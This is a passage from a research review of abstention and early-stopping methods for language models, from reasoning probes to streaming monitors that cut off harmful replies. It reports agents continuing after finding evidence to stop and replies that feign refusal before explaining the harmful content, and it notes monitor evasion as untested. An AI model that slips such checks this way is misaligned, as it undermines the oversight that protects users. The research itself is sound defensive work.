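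Rules based on a single signal, such as confidence or agreement between trial answers, did worse. When the researchers certified four of them together and deployed the one that used the least compute, it saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. If a signal is sometimes high for wrong answers, a rule based on it can meet a 5% risk target only with a cautious threshold, so the rule rarely stops early. The fixed budget shortens every long trace, including many that would have ended in a wrong answer anyway, and stopping those early loses no correct answers.

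Early-exit studies usually compare a new method with full reasoning, which can make the method look useful even if a fixed budget would save as much. A similar problem can arise in studies of abstention. Wrong traces tend to be longer than right ones, so giving up after a fixed number of tokens is a reasonable rule that needs no probe. The study of doubtful phrases includes such a limit, and its method clearly beats it. Davidov and colleagues' baselines for mathematics don't include one. Their probe checks every token, so longer traces have more chances to fall below the threshold. Comparing the probe with a length limit would help show how much the probe itself contributes.

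### Thresholds on new kinds of question

All these guarantees assume that new questions come from the same source as the calibration set. The experiments in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* break this assumption by applying thresholds set on GSM8K, with a target of 5%, to other questions. GSM-MC is the closest to GSM8K, while MMLU and MiP (52 questions from a set of competition problems) are much less similar. The table shows how often the system stopped on answerable questions when it used either a probe or Maxwise with words of doubt.

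| Model and signal | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B, probe | 3.0% | 4.4% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-14B, words of doubt | 9.0% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, probe | 6.0% | 2.6% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, words of doubt | 4.0% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

The probes stayed close to the target on the two sets of simpler problems but stopped 31% to 41% of good questions on the other two. For two smaller models, the range was 35% to 44%. An operator would have seen no sign of this in the original data, because the two probes in the table had AUCs of 0.998 and 0.9995 on held-out traces from GSM8K.

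To test whether the probes relied on a fragile mixture of features, the researchers fitted a simpler model that uses only the direction in the hidden states most strongly associated with ill-posed questions. With this simpler model, false stops on MiP and MMLU fell to between 2% and 19% for the two models in the table. But for Qwen3-14B, false stops rose to 11% on GSM-MC and 14% on UMWP, so the simpler model isn't a reliable fix.

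Length limits failed because harder questions need longer traces, and a limit set on school arithmetic cuts off good work on them. Averaged over the 12 models, a length limit wrongly stopped the model on 21% of good questions on MiP and 42% on GPQA.

A threshold can also stop too few answers. On GPQA, Maxwise with words of doubt stopped on only 2.6% of good questions, but it caught just 32% of the ill-posed ones, compared with 71% on GSM-MC. The researchers made the ill-posed questions by deleting context, so some may still have been answerable. GPT-5.4 Pro classified 7 of 50 sampled questions that way. On the other 43, the detection rate was 36%, so faulty test questions explain only a small part of the drop from GSM-MC.

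Wang and colleagues found that moving from short traces to long ones was a particular problem for their lower threshold, whose shape depends on how long the reasoning is likely to be. The upper threshold was less affected. When they calibrated on AIME and tested on GPQA, or the reverse, the corrected thresholds kept the risk within the target. The safety margin may have helped by offsetting part of the change.

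*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* has the most systematic test of such moves. For 44 pairs of benchmarks, the researchers calibrated early-exit policies on one benchmark and used them unchanged on the other. The fixed budget and the learned rule each exceeded the 5% risk target in 18 pairs. In the worst cases, they lost 50.8% and 45.0% of all questions, respectively.

The direction of the move mattered most. In the 22 pairs where the new benchmark had longer traces than the old one, the fixed budget exceeded the target 17 times and the learned rule 16 times. For example, when calibrated on GSM8K and moved to MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, the fixed budget lost 22.6% of questions and the learned rule lost 21.6%. In the other 22 pairs, the fixed budget exceeded the target once and the learned rule twice, but both were too cautious. The fixed budget saved 6.7% of tokens on average, while one calibrated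 on the new benchmark would have saved 24.3%. The learned rule was no safer than the fixed budget, even though it responds to each question separately.

Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the average risk below 5% in all 44 pairs. For the learned rule, the researchers could keep the old classifier and change only the threshold. They needed at least 59 labelled questions from the new benchmark. With 25 or 50, no early-exit policy passed the test, and the system went back to full reasoning.

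Keeping the old classifier reduced the token savings. With the Qwen3 models, the recalibrated rule saved 23.1% of tokens on average, compared with 28.2% after retraining the classifier on the new benchmark. With two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it saved 8.2%, or 14.3% after retraining, both less than the 19.4% saved by a recalibrated fixed budget. A new threshold can therefore restore the limit on risk even when the signal has become much less useful.

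An operator also has to notice when the questions change. A sudden rise in the abstention rate is one warning that can be measured without labels, but it could mean either more bad questions or more false stops. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* recommends a regular audit in which the model also reasons to the end on a sample of questions with known answers. For abstention, the operator would let some of the stopped traces finish in the background to check whether false stops have increased.

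## Testing the rule against refusing at the start

If a probe's output were exactly V, checking during the answer would never earn less on average than refusing from the prompt with the same r. Real probes make errors, so only experiments can show whether the extra checks help, and the results depend on how researchers set up the comparison.

### What a fair test needs

Both systems should abstain equally often, because a system can usually raise its selective accuracy just by answering fewer questions. Equal rates also take the fallback out of the comparison. If two systems both abstain on a share *a* of prompts, the fallback adds *a*·r to the average reward of each, so whatever r is,

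difference in J = (1 − *a*) × (difference in selective accuracy)

Large gaps in selective accuracy look less impressive at high abstention rates because the model answers few questions. With 90% abstention, a lead of 30 percentage points means three more right answers per 100 questions.

The baseline that decides at the start whether to refuse needs the same training data as the probe that reads the answer. Otherwise a gain may come from better training and not from later checks. The test should count tokens and report how many right answers each system gives up, which selective accuracy hides. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving the shares of all tasks that end in success, in error and in a fallback. The paper counts one method as better than another only if the first has at least as many successes and no more errors, and improves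 on at least one of the two.

A fair test also needs a baseline that decides after the answer is complete. In their mathematics experiments, Arora and colleagues include a model that states its confidence along with its answer, and they withhold the answer if the confidence is below a threshold.

One baseline isolates the effect of stopping early by letting every trace finish, then discarding those whose lowest reading was below the threshold. It has the same selective accuracy as a system that stops at the first low reading, because both discard the same traces. Any gain in accuracy over refusing at the start therefore comes from the extra readings, and stopping early only saves tokens.

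### Two small models on mathematics

Davidov and colleagues ran their main experiments on Phi-3-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without abstention, Phi-3 got 87% of GSM8K's grade-school problems right and Qwen got 88%. On OlympiadBench's competition problems, Phi-3 got 16% right and Qwen got 43%.

The researchers compared their rule with three other ways of deciding whether to abstain. The first was a probe of the same two-layer design that reads the hidden state at a single position. The second was self-assessment, which asked the model "Can you correctly answer this question?" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The third was the language model itself, fine-tuned to output one special token for abstaining and another for answering. They tested each method at the start of the answer and again at token 20 on GSM8K or token 100 on OlympiadBench,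 retraining the probe and the fine-tuned model for the later position. All results are averages over five retrainings of the probe.

Checking every token gave the highest selective accuracy for both models, on both benchmarks and at every abstention rate. The gap was widest on OlympiadBench at 90% abstention:

| System | Phi-3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Never abstaining | 16% | 43% |
| Best up-front baseline | 34% | 69% |
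| Best fixed-position baseline | 33% | 75% |
| Checking every token | 64% | 91% |

On GSM8K, the rule reached 92% accuracy with both models when it abstained on 10% of questions, and 99% when it abstained on 90%. Among the baselines that decide whether to abstain before answering, the prompt-only probe did best. Self-assessment and fine-tuning were often no better than never abstaining.

The model has to write some tokens before the rule can stop it, so the rule saves less computation than refusing at the start. At 10% abstention, the rule saved 63% to 86% as much computation as the prompt-only probe, and at 90% abstention it saved 92% to 95% as much. If all traces were equally long, refusing 10% of prompts at the start would save 10% of the tokens, and the rule would save roughly 6% to 9%.

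The advantage also held when the benchmark changed. A probe trained on one of the two sets and tested on the other still beat all the baselines, even though the baselines were trained on the set used for the test. Both sets consist of mathematics problems, however, so they are fairly similar. Random noise in the estimates reduced the rule's lead over never abstaining but didn't eliminate it at any noise level tested.

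Davidov and colleagues also compared the methods at equal r, using the value of r that each threshold implies. Their rule had a higher J than every baseline, and a higher J than never abstaining or always using the fallback. The propositions predict this result when the values of V are exact. But this comparison requires fitting a separate estimate of r for each method and threshold, so the results at equal abstention rates are firmer evidence.

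The best fixed-position baseline did puzzlingly badly on GSM8K. At 70% abstention, its selective accuracy was 87.1% with Phi-3 and 88.5% with Qwen, almost exactly what stopping answers at random would give. The rule reached 97.5% and 99.0%. At abstention rates of 60% to 80%, half of the rule's stops came within the first 9 to 14 tokens. A probe at token 20 is based on more of the answer than most of those stops were, so it should do much better than chance.

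Differences in training may explain part of the gap. A fixed-position probe learns from one token per trace, while Davidov and colleagues' probe learns from every token and took several times as long to train. The rule also lets through only answers that pass every later check, which a single check at token 20 can't do. Reading the every-token probe only at token 20, or only at the prompt, would separate the effect of better training from that of checking more often. Until someone runs that test, the gap is weaker evidence for continuous checking than its size suggests.

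### Right answers per 100 questions

Selective accuracy covers only the answers that users receive. The table gives the results per 100 questions. The last column is the break-even fallback value, the share of stopped answers that would have been correct if finished.

| Model, benchmark and abstention rate | Right answers, never abstaining | Right answers, with the rule | Wrong answers, with the rule | Break-even r |
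|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, OlympiadBench, 90% | 16 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.11 |
| Qwen, OlympiadBench, 90% | 43 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Phi-3, GSM8K, 10% | 87 | 82.8 | 7.2 | 0.42 |
| Qwen, GSM8K, 10% | 88 | 82.8 | 7.2 | 0.52 |
| Phi-3, GSM8K, 90% | 87 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Qwen, GSM8K, 90% | 88 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.87 |

For Phi-3 on OlympiadBench, accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 16% to 64%, but right answers per 100 questions fall from 16 to 6.4. Wrong answers fall much further, from 84 to 3.6. This is worthwhile if the fallback is worth more than 0.11. Even a bare "I don't know" may be worth more than that when wrong answers do some harm. Qwen loses about 34 right answers and avoids 56 wrong ones, so its fallback has to be worth more than 0.38.

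These break-even values only show when abstaining at that rate beats never abstaining, and another rate may be better still. If r were 0.4, an operator using Qwen should probably stop fewer than 90% of the answers. On average, 38% of the stopped answers would have been right, but those closest to the threshold would have been right more often, so it is better to let those finish. If the fallback is worth more than 0.91, Qwen shouldn't answer at all, because the answers it still gives are right only 91% of the time.

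On GSM8K the models make few mistakes, so even at 10% abstention, about half of the stopped answers would have been right. A better probe could improve these figures a lot, because both models get more than ten questions in 100 wrong and a perfect signal would stop only wrong answers.

No signal could do much better at 90% abstention. Phi-3 gets only 13 GSM8K problems in 100 wrong, so stopping on any 90 of them must cut off at least 77 answers that would have been right. Davidov and colleagues describe abstention rates of 60% to 80% as natural for mathematics, with the stopped questions going to a stronger solver or a human reviewer. On GSM8K at 70%, more than 80% of the stopped answers would have been right. To be worth using, the stronger solver would have to beat that rate on the same questions by enough to justify its price.

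Measured in right answers, the rule's lead over the baselines is at least as large on GSM8K, the easy benchmark, as on OlympiadBench. Its lead in selective accuracy is much smaller on GSM8K, and Davidov and colleagues find that the lead is most pronounced on harder problems. On OlympiadBench at 90% abstention, the rule gives 3.0 more right answers per 100 questions for Phi-3 and 1.6 more for Qwen. On GSM8K at 70% abstention, its selective accuracy is about 10 percentage points higher than that of the best fixed-position baseline for each model. Because the system answers three times as many questions at that rate, the rule gives 3.1 more right answers per 100 questions for Phi-3 and about the same for Qwen.

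Davidov and colleagues also measured what share of the stopped answers would have been wrong. At every abstention rate, the share was higher than for random stopping or any baseline. For Phi-3 on OlympiadBench at 90% abstention, the figures above imply that about 89% of the stopped answers would have been wrong, compared with 84% for random stopping. The difference is small, again mostly because a system that stops nearly everything can't be very selective.

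### The missing comparison with a finished answer

All of these baselines decide at the start or at one fixed token. Davidov and colleagues explain that they chose tasks where a program can check the finished answer, so their open question is whether errors can be caught before the model generates the full answer. That makes sense for code with a test suite, but when a pupil asks a model for help with homework, neither the pupil nor the operator has the solution. The operator's system would also need to estimate whether the finished answer is correct, and the natural baseline for that is a probe that reads the last token.

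*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) gives some idea of what waiting can achieve. The method trains Qwen3 models to assess their solutions after writing them and to attach a confidence. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.75 improved selective accuracy by 10 percentage points but lost 5 right answers per 100 attempts. The system still answered more than 80% of the time, so at least a quarter of its abstentions discarded a right answer. The models and problems differ from those of Davidov and colleagues, so the figures don't show which approach is better.

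The age of the models also limits these results. Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math date from 2024, and current models solve far harder problems than those in OlympiadBench. As a model improves on a given set of questions, its results there should become more like those on GSM8K, where few errors are left to catch and each false stop does a lot of harm. The rule would then be useful mainly on questions near the limit of what the model can do.

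Newer reasoning models write traces of thousands of tokens, while Phi-3 and Qwen often needed only a few hundred on GSM8K. Stopping a longer trace can save more tokens, but a noisy probe also has more chances to stop a good answer. The experiments on mathematics can't show which effect is larger.

### Short questions about facts

Obeso and colleagues tested mid-answer stopping on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They used their probe with adapters to look for invented names, dates and other entities. If any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped and replied with something like "I don't know".

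At a threshold of 1, the system never steps in. At that setting, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. When the threshold was lowered, it answered fewer questions, but a higher share of its answers were right. The table compares five models without the monitor and with it at a threshold of 0.5. The last column can be calculated from the other four.

| Model | Attempted, no monitor | Accuracy, no monitor | Attempted, with monitor | Accuracy, with monitor | Right answers lost |
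|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% | 27.9% | 19.1% | 50.4% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% | 19.7% | 2.2% | 48.8% | 46% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% | 18.6% | 7.6% | 37.6% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 23.2% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% | 5.5% | 11.2% | 11.3% | 71% |

Accuracy rose for every model, and roughly doubled or more for four of them. But the monitor also removed 46% to 71% of the right answers. Obeso and colleagues consider losing about half the right answers too much for practical use.

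Whether the monitor stops too many right answers depends on how much harm wrong answers do. With the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B goes from about 21 right and 55 wrong answers per 100 questions to 10 right and 9 wrong. Only a fifth of the stopped answers would have been right, so stopping improves on answering whenever the fallback is worth more than 0.20.

Effective reliability, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, rises from −0.34 to about 0. This is a large improvement, but a system that never answers would also score 0.

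The experiment compares each monitored model only with the same model without monitoring, so it shows that the probe's signal is useful, but not that stopping partway is better than refusing at the start. A probe run only on the prompt might already detect that a question is about an obscure person on whom the model has no information. Answers on SimpleQA are also short, so stopping early saves few tokens. Stopping partway could have more of an advantage on a long biography, because the prompt gives little indication of which dates the model will invent.

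### How often models notice a faulty question

When a question is ill-posed, the fault is in the prompt, so a system could in principle refuse before the model writes anything. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models detect such faults without help. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with missing details, false premises or no known answer. A language model judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

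Depending on the question set, the models abstained on anywhere from nearly all the unanswerable questions (a set of well-known unknowns) to almost none (MediQ, a medical set). Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. Training for reasoning made models abstain less, with two reasoning models abstaining 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Raising the limit on one model's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining.

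As in the study of doubtful phrases, the traces often expressed doubt even when the final answer didn't.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models 1,000 faulty mathematics problems from a set called SUM, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. When a model failed to abstain, it either made up the missing information and gave a definite answer, or kept reformulating the problem until it ran out of tokens.

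The researchers then interrupted the traces that had run out of tokens at each "wait" and asked for an answer. The model abstained at one of these points in more than half of the traces. They also trained probes to tell answerable from unanswerable questions. The probes became steadily more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time. This is direct evidence that the trace adds information beyond the prompt, even when the fault was in the prompt from the start.

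Their remedy monitors the reasoning with such a probe and encourages the model to abstain when the probe indicates that the question is unanswerable. The table shows how often each model abstained on SUM's unanswerable problems and how many tokens it used on them.

| Model | Abstained, prompt only | Abstained, with probe | Tokens, prompt only | Tokens, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 5,088 | 2,419 |
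| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 4,878 | 2,247 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 3,820 | 2,621 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 4,411 | 2,912 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 3,713 | 2,311 |

Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. The probe helped most with models that rarely abstained without it. It raised the abstention rate by 53 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B but by only 24 for Qwen3-14B.

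Dynasor-CoT, an early-exit method, raised Qwen3-14B's abstention rate from 54% to 66% and used only 1,375 tokens, though accuracy on answerable problems fell by about 3 points. So some of the benefit comes from cutting the reasoning short while the model is still likely to abstain.

### Stopping rules against better prompts

The easiest alternative to a stopping rule is an instruction in the prompt. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* compares its two rules with two instructions on 12 reasoning models. The first instruction is to answer only if confident and otherwise to say "I am not sure," and the second is to approach problems critically and point out anything unreasonable. The table gives the share of ill-posed questions on which the model abstained or the rule stopped it. The Maxwise rule uses the highest density of doubtful phrases, and the renewal rule tests the gaps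 between those phrases.

| Method | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 6.8% | 9.0% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| "Answer only if confident" | 5.4% | 10.1% | 0.5% | 12.2% |
| "Be critical" | 5.7% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 15.5% |
| Renewal rule | 69.8% | 46.8% | 71.2% | 66.4% |
| Maxwise | 70.9% | 48.7% | 73.4% | 75.3% |

The rules stopped answers to between 47% and 75% of ill-posed questions, with average false-stop rates of at most 5.5%. The instructions helped only on MMLU, where asking for confidence also lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 5 percentage points. On the other benchmarks, the instructions changed accuracy by less than 1 point. The renewal rule saved 38% to 63% of the tokens on ill-posed questions, slightly less than Maxwise saved.

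The instructions behind this seemingly overwhelming gap were probably weak. Neither plainly tells the model that information may be missing and that it should then reply "I don't know". Liu and colleagues' prompt does both, and also forbids additional assumptions. With this prompt alone, Qwen3-14B abstained on 82% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 50%. On the same benchmark, Maxwise stopped them on 69% and 43%.

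These figures suggest that much of the advantage in the table would disappear against a better prompt. They don't prove that a good prompt beats a stopping rule, because the two studies used different samples and counted abstentions differently. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a carefully written system prompt made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, without many more unnecessary abstentions.

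A good prompt and a monitor can also work together. When Liu and colleagues added their probe to the prompt on UMWP, abstention rose from 82% to 93% for Qwen3-14B and from 50% to 60% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. This gain of about 10 points over a strong prompt is probably a better guide to what monitoring adds than a gain of 40 or more over a weak one. With the probe, Qwen3-14B also used a quarter fewer tokens on these problems, but R1-Distill-Qwen-14B used slightly more.

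The comparison also lacks a classifier that decides from the prompt alone. The study's other baselines all act during the reasoning, so it doesn't show whether an up-front check would have caught the same questions without generating any tokens.

### Newer models

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results to *AbstentionBench*. It compared reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with 83 people. Even when the prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to stop reasoning and abstain if so, they abstained less reliably than the people did. The people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones.

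The researchers also marked the sentences in which a model reasoned about missing information. The models identified the gap within about the first quarter of the trace, so most of what followed may have been unnecessary. A monitor that could reliably recognize that point would save more tokens than a check at the end and need less guesswork than a check at the start.

More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem in other settings either. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests models that plan a robot's actions from an image and an instruction. The instruction may refer to an object that isn't there. Abstention rates ranged from 9% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Within OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family, size made little difference, and models abstained less often at higher reasoning effort.

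A model can abstain often without abstaining on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one, which should have made abstention much more common. It rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. The models therefore differ mostly in their general tendency to abstain, which is another reason to compare systems at equal abstention rates.

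The closest match to mid-answer stopping comes from tests of agents. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes tasks in which the reason to stop appears only while the agent is working. Claude Opus 4.7 handled 79% of these runs correctly, GPT-5.5 68% and Kimi K2.5 49%. For all 15 models compared, the most common failure was to find the evidence and continue anyway. This happened in 17.5% to 34% of runs, far more often than acting before looking. In those runs, the evidence was already in the prefix when the agent continued, so a separate monitor could have used it to stop the agent in time.

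## Stopping an answer that turns harmful

The part of a harmful reply that the user has already read can do damage even if the model stops there, whereas a wrong step in a calculation may do none until the final answer. A late stop prevents some kinds of harm better than others. Instructions for making a weapon may be useless without the last step, but a reply that reveals somebody's home address does all its harm in the line that contains the address.

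The threshold rule still applies, with V as the chance that the finished reply will be harmless. Suppose a harmless reply is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a harmful reply −19. The conversion formula gives r = (0 + 19)/(1 + 19) = 0.95, so the system should stop when the chance of harm exceeds 5%. This calculation gives stopping the same value at every position, which is wrong once harmful text is on the screen.

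### Harmless replies to harmful-looking prompts

Refusing based on the prompt alone prevents any exposure to harmful text, but many prompts that look harmful get harmless replies. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing the steps.

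To measure how often the prompt and the reply differ in this way, they took 6,000 prompts from four public sources and collected replies from seven open models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. Dropping 56 replies without a clear verdict left 41,944 prompt-reply pairs. Only 1,535 of the replies (3.66%) were harmful, although the sources had labeled 53% of the prompts "malicious". The prompt and reply labels matched on 50.46% of the pairs, and about 47% would match by chance given how often each label occurs.

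Almost all the mismatches are malicious prompts with harmless replies. Based on the totals, about 97% of the harmful replies came from prompts labelled malicious. Refusing all those prompts would therefore prevent nearly all the harmful replies, but it would also block about 14 harmless replies for every harmful one.

This comparison makes prompt labels look worse than it should because of the mix of sources. Of the malicious prompts, 84% are labeled that way because they are prompt injections, text that tries to override a model's instructions, which can be an attack without asking for anything dangerous. The other 16% come from AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions. Results for AdvBench alone would better show how often a harmful request gets a harmless reply.

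Which prompts led to harm also depended on the model. The share of replies that were harmful ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one model, 159 drew one from exactly one model, and only 18, or 3.5%, drew one from all seven. Another 43 drew harmful replies from all three Gemma models and no others. Some of this variation may be chance, since each model answered each prompt only once.

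A single prompt label therefore can't be right for every model. An operator could still refuse at the start by training a prompt classifier on the replies of the one model it uses.

The harmful rate also depends on the judge. Two people labelled 1,050 of the pairs, and both people's labels matched Gemini's for 90% of them. But one person marked 161 replies as harmful and the other marked 103, while Gemini marked 163. By the second person's standard, the harmful rate would be more than a third lower.

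### What the reply adds to the prompt

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned five existing safety classifiers on prompts and full replies together. They tested each classifier with and without the reply on 6,998 prompt–reply pairs, 3.56% of which were harmful. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful pairs that the classifier flags) across all thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.04 on these pairs, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

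| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, with reply | Precision, prompt only | Precision, with reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 47% | 64% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 46% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.052 | 0.885 | 7% | 75% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.379 | 0.685 | 49% | 58% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 48% | 60% |

Every classifier did better when given the reply. The test set contains about 249 harmful prompt-reply pairs. Llama Guard, given the reply, caught about 218 of them and wrongly flagged about 73 harmless pairs. The best classifier using the prompt alone, LAYA, caught about 153 and wrongly flagged about 167.

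The comparison is unfair to up-front refusal, however, because all five classifiers were trained on prompts with replies and then tested on prompts alone. Llama Guard's score of 0.052 mainly reflects the missing reply. Mishra and colleagues say a classifier trained only on prompts might do better, but they didn't train one. The benefit of reading the reply could therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

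They also tested how early the signal appears by showing each classifier only the first part of the reply, in steps of 10%. With 30% of the text, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they had with the full reply. For four of the five, most of the gain between no reply and 30% came in the first 10%. Llama Guard's AUPRC rose from about 0.05 with no reply to about 0.78 at 30% and 0.885 with the full reply.

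LAYA already had 72% of its final score before the reply began, so the percentages are less impressive than they sound. But an early signal is plausible, because many replies open by declining or agreeing to help. The classifiers might also do better on short prefixes if they were trained on them and used thresholds set for them.

Mishra and colleagues didn't run a monitor that stops replies, so their results don't show how many harmless replies such a monitor would cut off, or how much harmful text users would see before the reply stopped. The tests also cover only single questions to open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, not longer conversations or commercial models.

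### How a streaming monitor works

Training a streaming monitor, which reads each token as the model writes it, requires labels that show which parts of a reply are harmful. Most safety datasets label only the reply as a whole. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built FineHarm, a dataset with labels for individual words in about 29,000 replies.

They first had a language model split each reply into sentences and mark the harmful ones. They kept only replies where these marks agreed with the label for the whole reply. In each harmful sentence, they then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the other words as harmless. This method is crude because a harmless noun in a harmful sentence gets the wrong label. But in a trial it worked better than two alternatives, one of which was to ask GPT-4o-mini to make the reply harmless by deleting as few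 words as possible.

Their monitor is a Qwen2.5 model with two scoring parts. One gives every token a harm score as the text arrives. The other reads the last token and judges the whole reply, but it operates only during training, where it teaches the monitor what the early tokens lead to. A consistency constraint links the two. If the whole reply looks harmful, at least one token should look harmful too. With *c* as the predicted chance that the reply is harmful and *m* as the highest token score, the training penalty is

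−log(1 − *c* + *c*·*m*)

If *c* is 0.9 and the highest token score is only 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. Raising that token score to 0.9 cuts the penalty to 0.09. The constraint barely penalizes the reverse mismatch. If *c* is 0.1 and the highest token score is 0.9, the penalty is 0.01, so the monitor has to learn from the token labels not to flag words in harmless replies.

The results fit this reading. Without the constraint, the 7-billion-parameter monitor caught fewer harmful replies (92.4% instead of 97.2%), but its precision rose from 97.1% to 99.0%.

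In use, the monitor counts the tokens, consecutive or not, whose score passes a threshold, and stops the reply when the count reaches *k*. As Li and colleagues raised *k* from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. They used *k* = 4 for their main results. The operator of a children's service might choose a lower *k* and accept more false stops.

Training on partial text greatly reduced the number of harmless replies that were wrongly stopped. Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier of the same size on complete replies. It wrongly flagged 7% of harmless replies when given the complete text, but wrongly stopped 37% when applied to growing prefixes. Their monitor wrongly stopped 2.3%.

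The monitor caught about half of the harmful replies within the first 10% of their length and more than 80% within the first 30%. On average, it read 18% of a reply before stopping it. Harmful replies in FineHarm average about 416 words, so if the text is displayed without delay, a user might typically see around 75 words. Some of those may be a harmless introduction, but 75 words are enough for a threat or a short set of instructions.

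### Early detection can be too easy

High scores for early detection may mean only that the harm starts early. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) found that only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe replies in their first training set contained any safe text before the harm. A monitor can do well on such data by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply. To test for this, they paired a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt. A monitor trained on the first set handled only 13.9% of these pairs correctly.

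They then trained it further on 106,043 replies designed around its mistakes, including many that turn harmful partway through, and averaged the weights of the old and new models. On six benchmarks, false positives fell by 38%. The average F1, which combines precision and recall into one score out of 100, rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

Li and colleagues' monitor doesn't seem to rely heavily on the shortcut of judging a reply by its prompt. About 37% of the harmless replies in FineHarm answer harmful prompts, so a monitor that judged only the prompt would wrongly stop about that share of harmless replies.

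A reply's opening can also make it look safer than it is. Lenin and colleagues describe replies that begin "I can't help with that" and then explain how people generally do what was asked about. A system that checked only the first sentence would let these through, which is a good reason to keep monitoring after an apparent refusal.

Alibaba's open guard Qwen3Guard-Stream uses a method that needs more computation to find where harm begins. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) took each prefix of an unsafe reply and had several language models continue it. A prefix passed the first test if a guard that reads complete text classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial. A second model then classified the prefix alone, because a model might continue even a harmless opening with something harmful. The first token to pass both tests marks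 the start of the harm, and every later token gets the same label.

The finished monitor scores each token as safe, controversial or unsafe. It flags a reply only after two suspicious tokens in a row, so that one odd score doesn't end the reply. On average, its F1 was about two points lower than that of the version that reads complete replies, a fairly small loss for being able to judge a reply during generation.

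Zhao and colleagues also asked people to mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies. In about 86% of the replies, the monitor's first flag fell within that sentence. When the text also included the model's reasoning, which tends to be long and informal, the monitor detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 cases.

The 86% is weak evidence that the monitor can catch a reply that changes course, because the unsafe sentence is the first one in 91% of the 813 replies, according to *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), which used the same set. These tests also don't measure whether people who know how the monitor works can evade it.

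### Forecasting harm before it appears

Qwen3Guard-Stream detects text that is already unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues trained a monitor, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful the rest of the reply is likely to be, which corresponds to estimating V. After the opening "To build a bomb, first you must", a forecaster should give a high risk even though a detector may still find no harm.

Each training label was the average of a safety guard's scores for 16 sampled continuations of a prefix, four from each of four language models. If 12 of the 16 scored 1 and the rest 0, the label would be 0.75. "The" therefore isn't labeled dangerous just because one reply that begins with it turns harmful, since most continuations of that word are harmless.

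The table compares the two monitors, each with 8 billion parameters, on the 813 unsafe replies. A stop is on time if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence. The last column comes from a separate set of harmless replies that share many words with unsafe ones.

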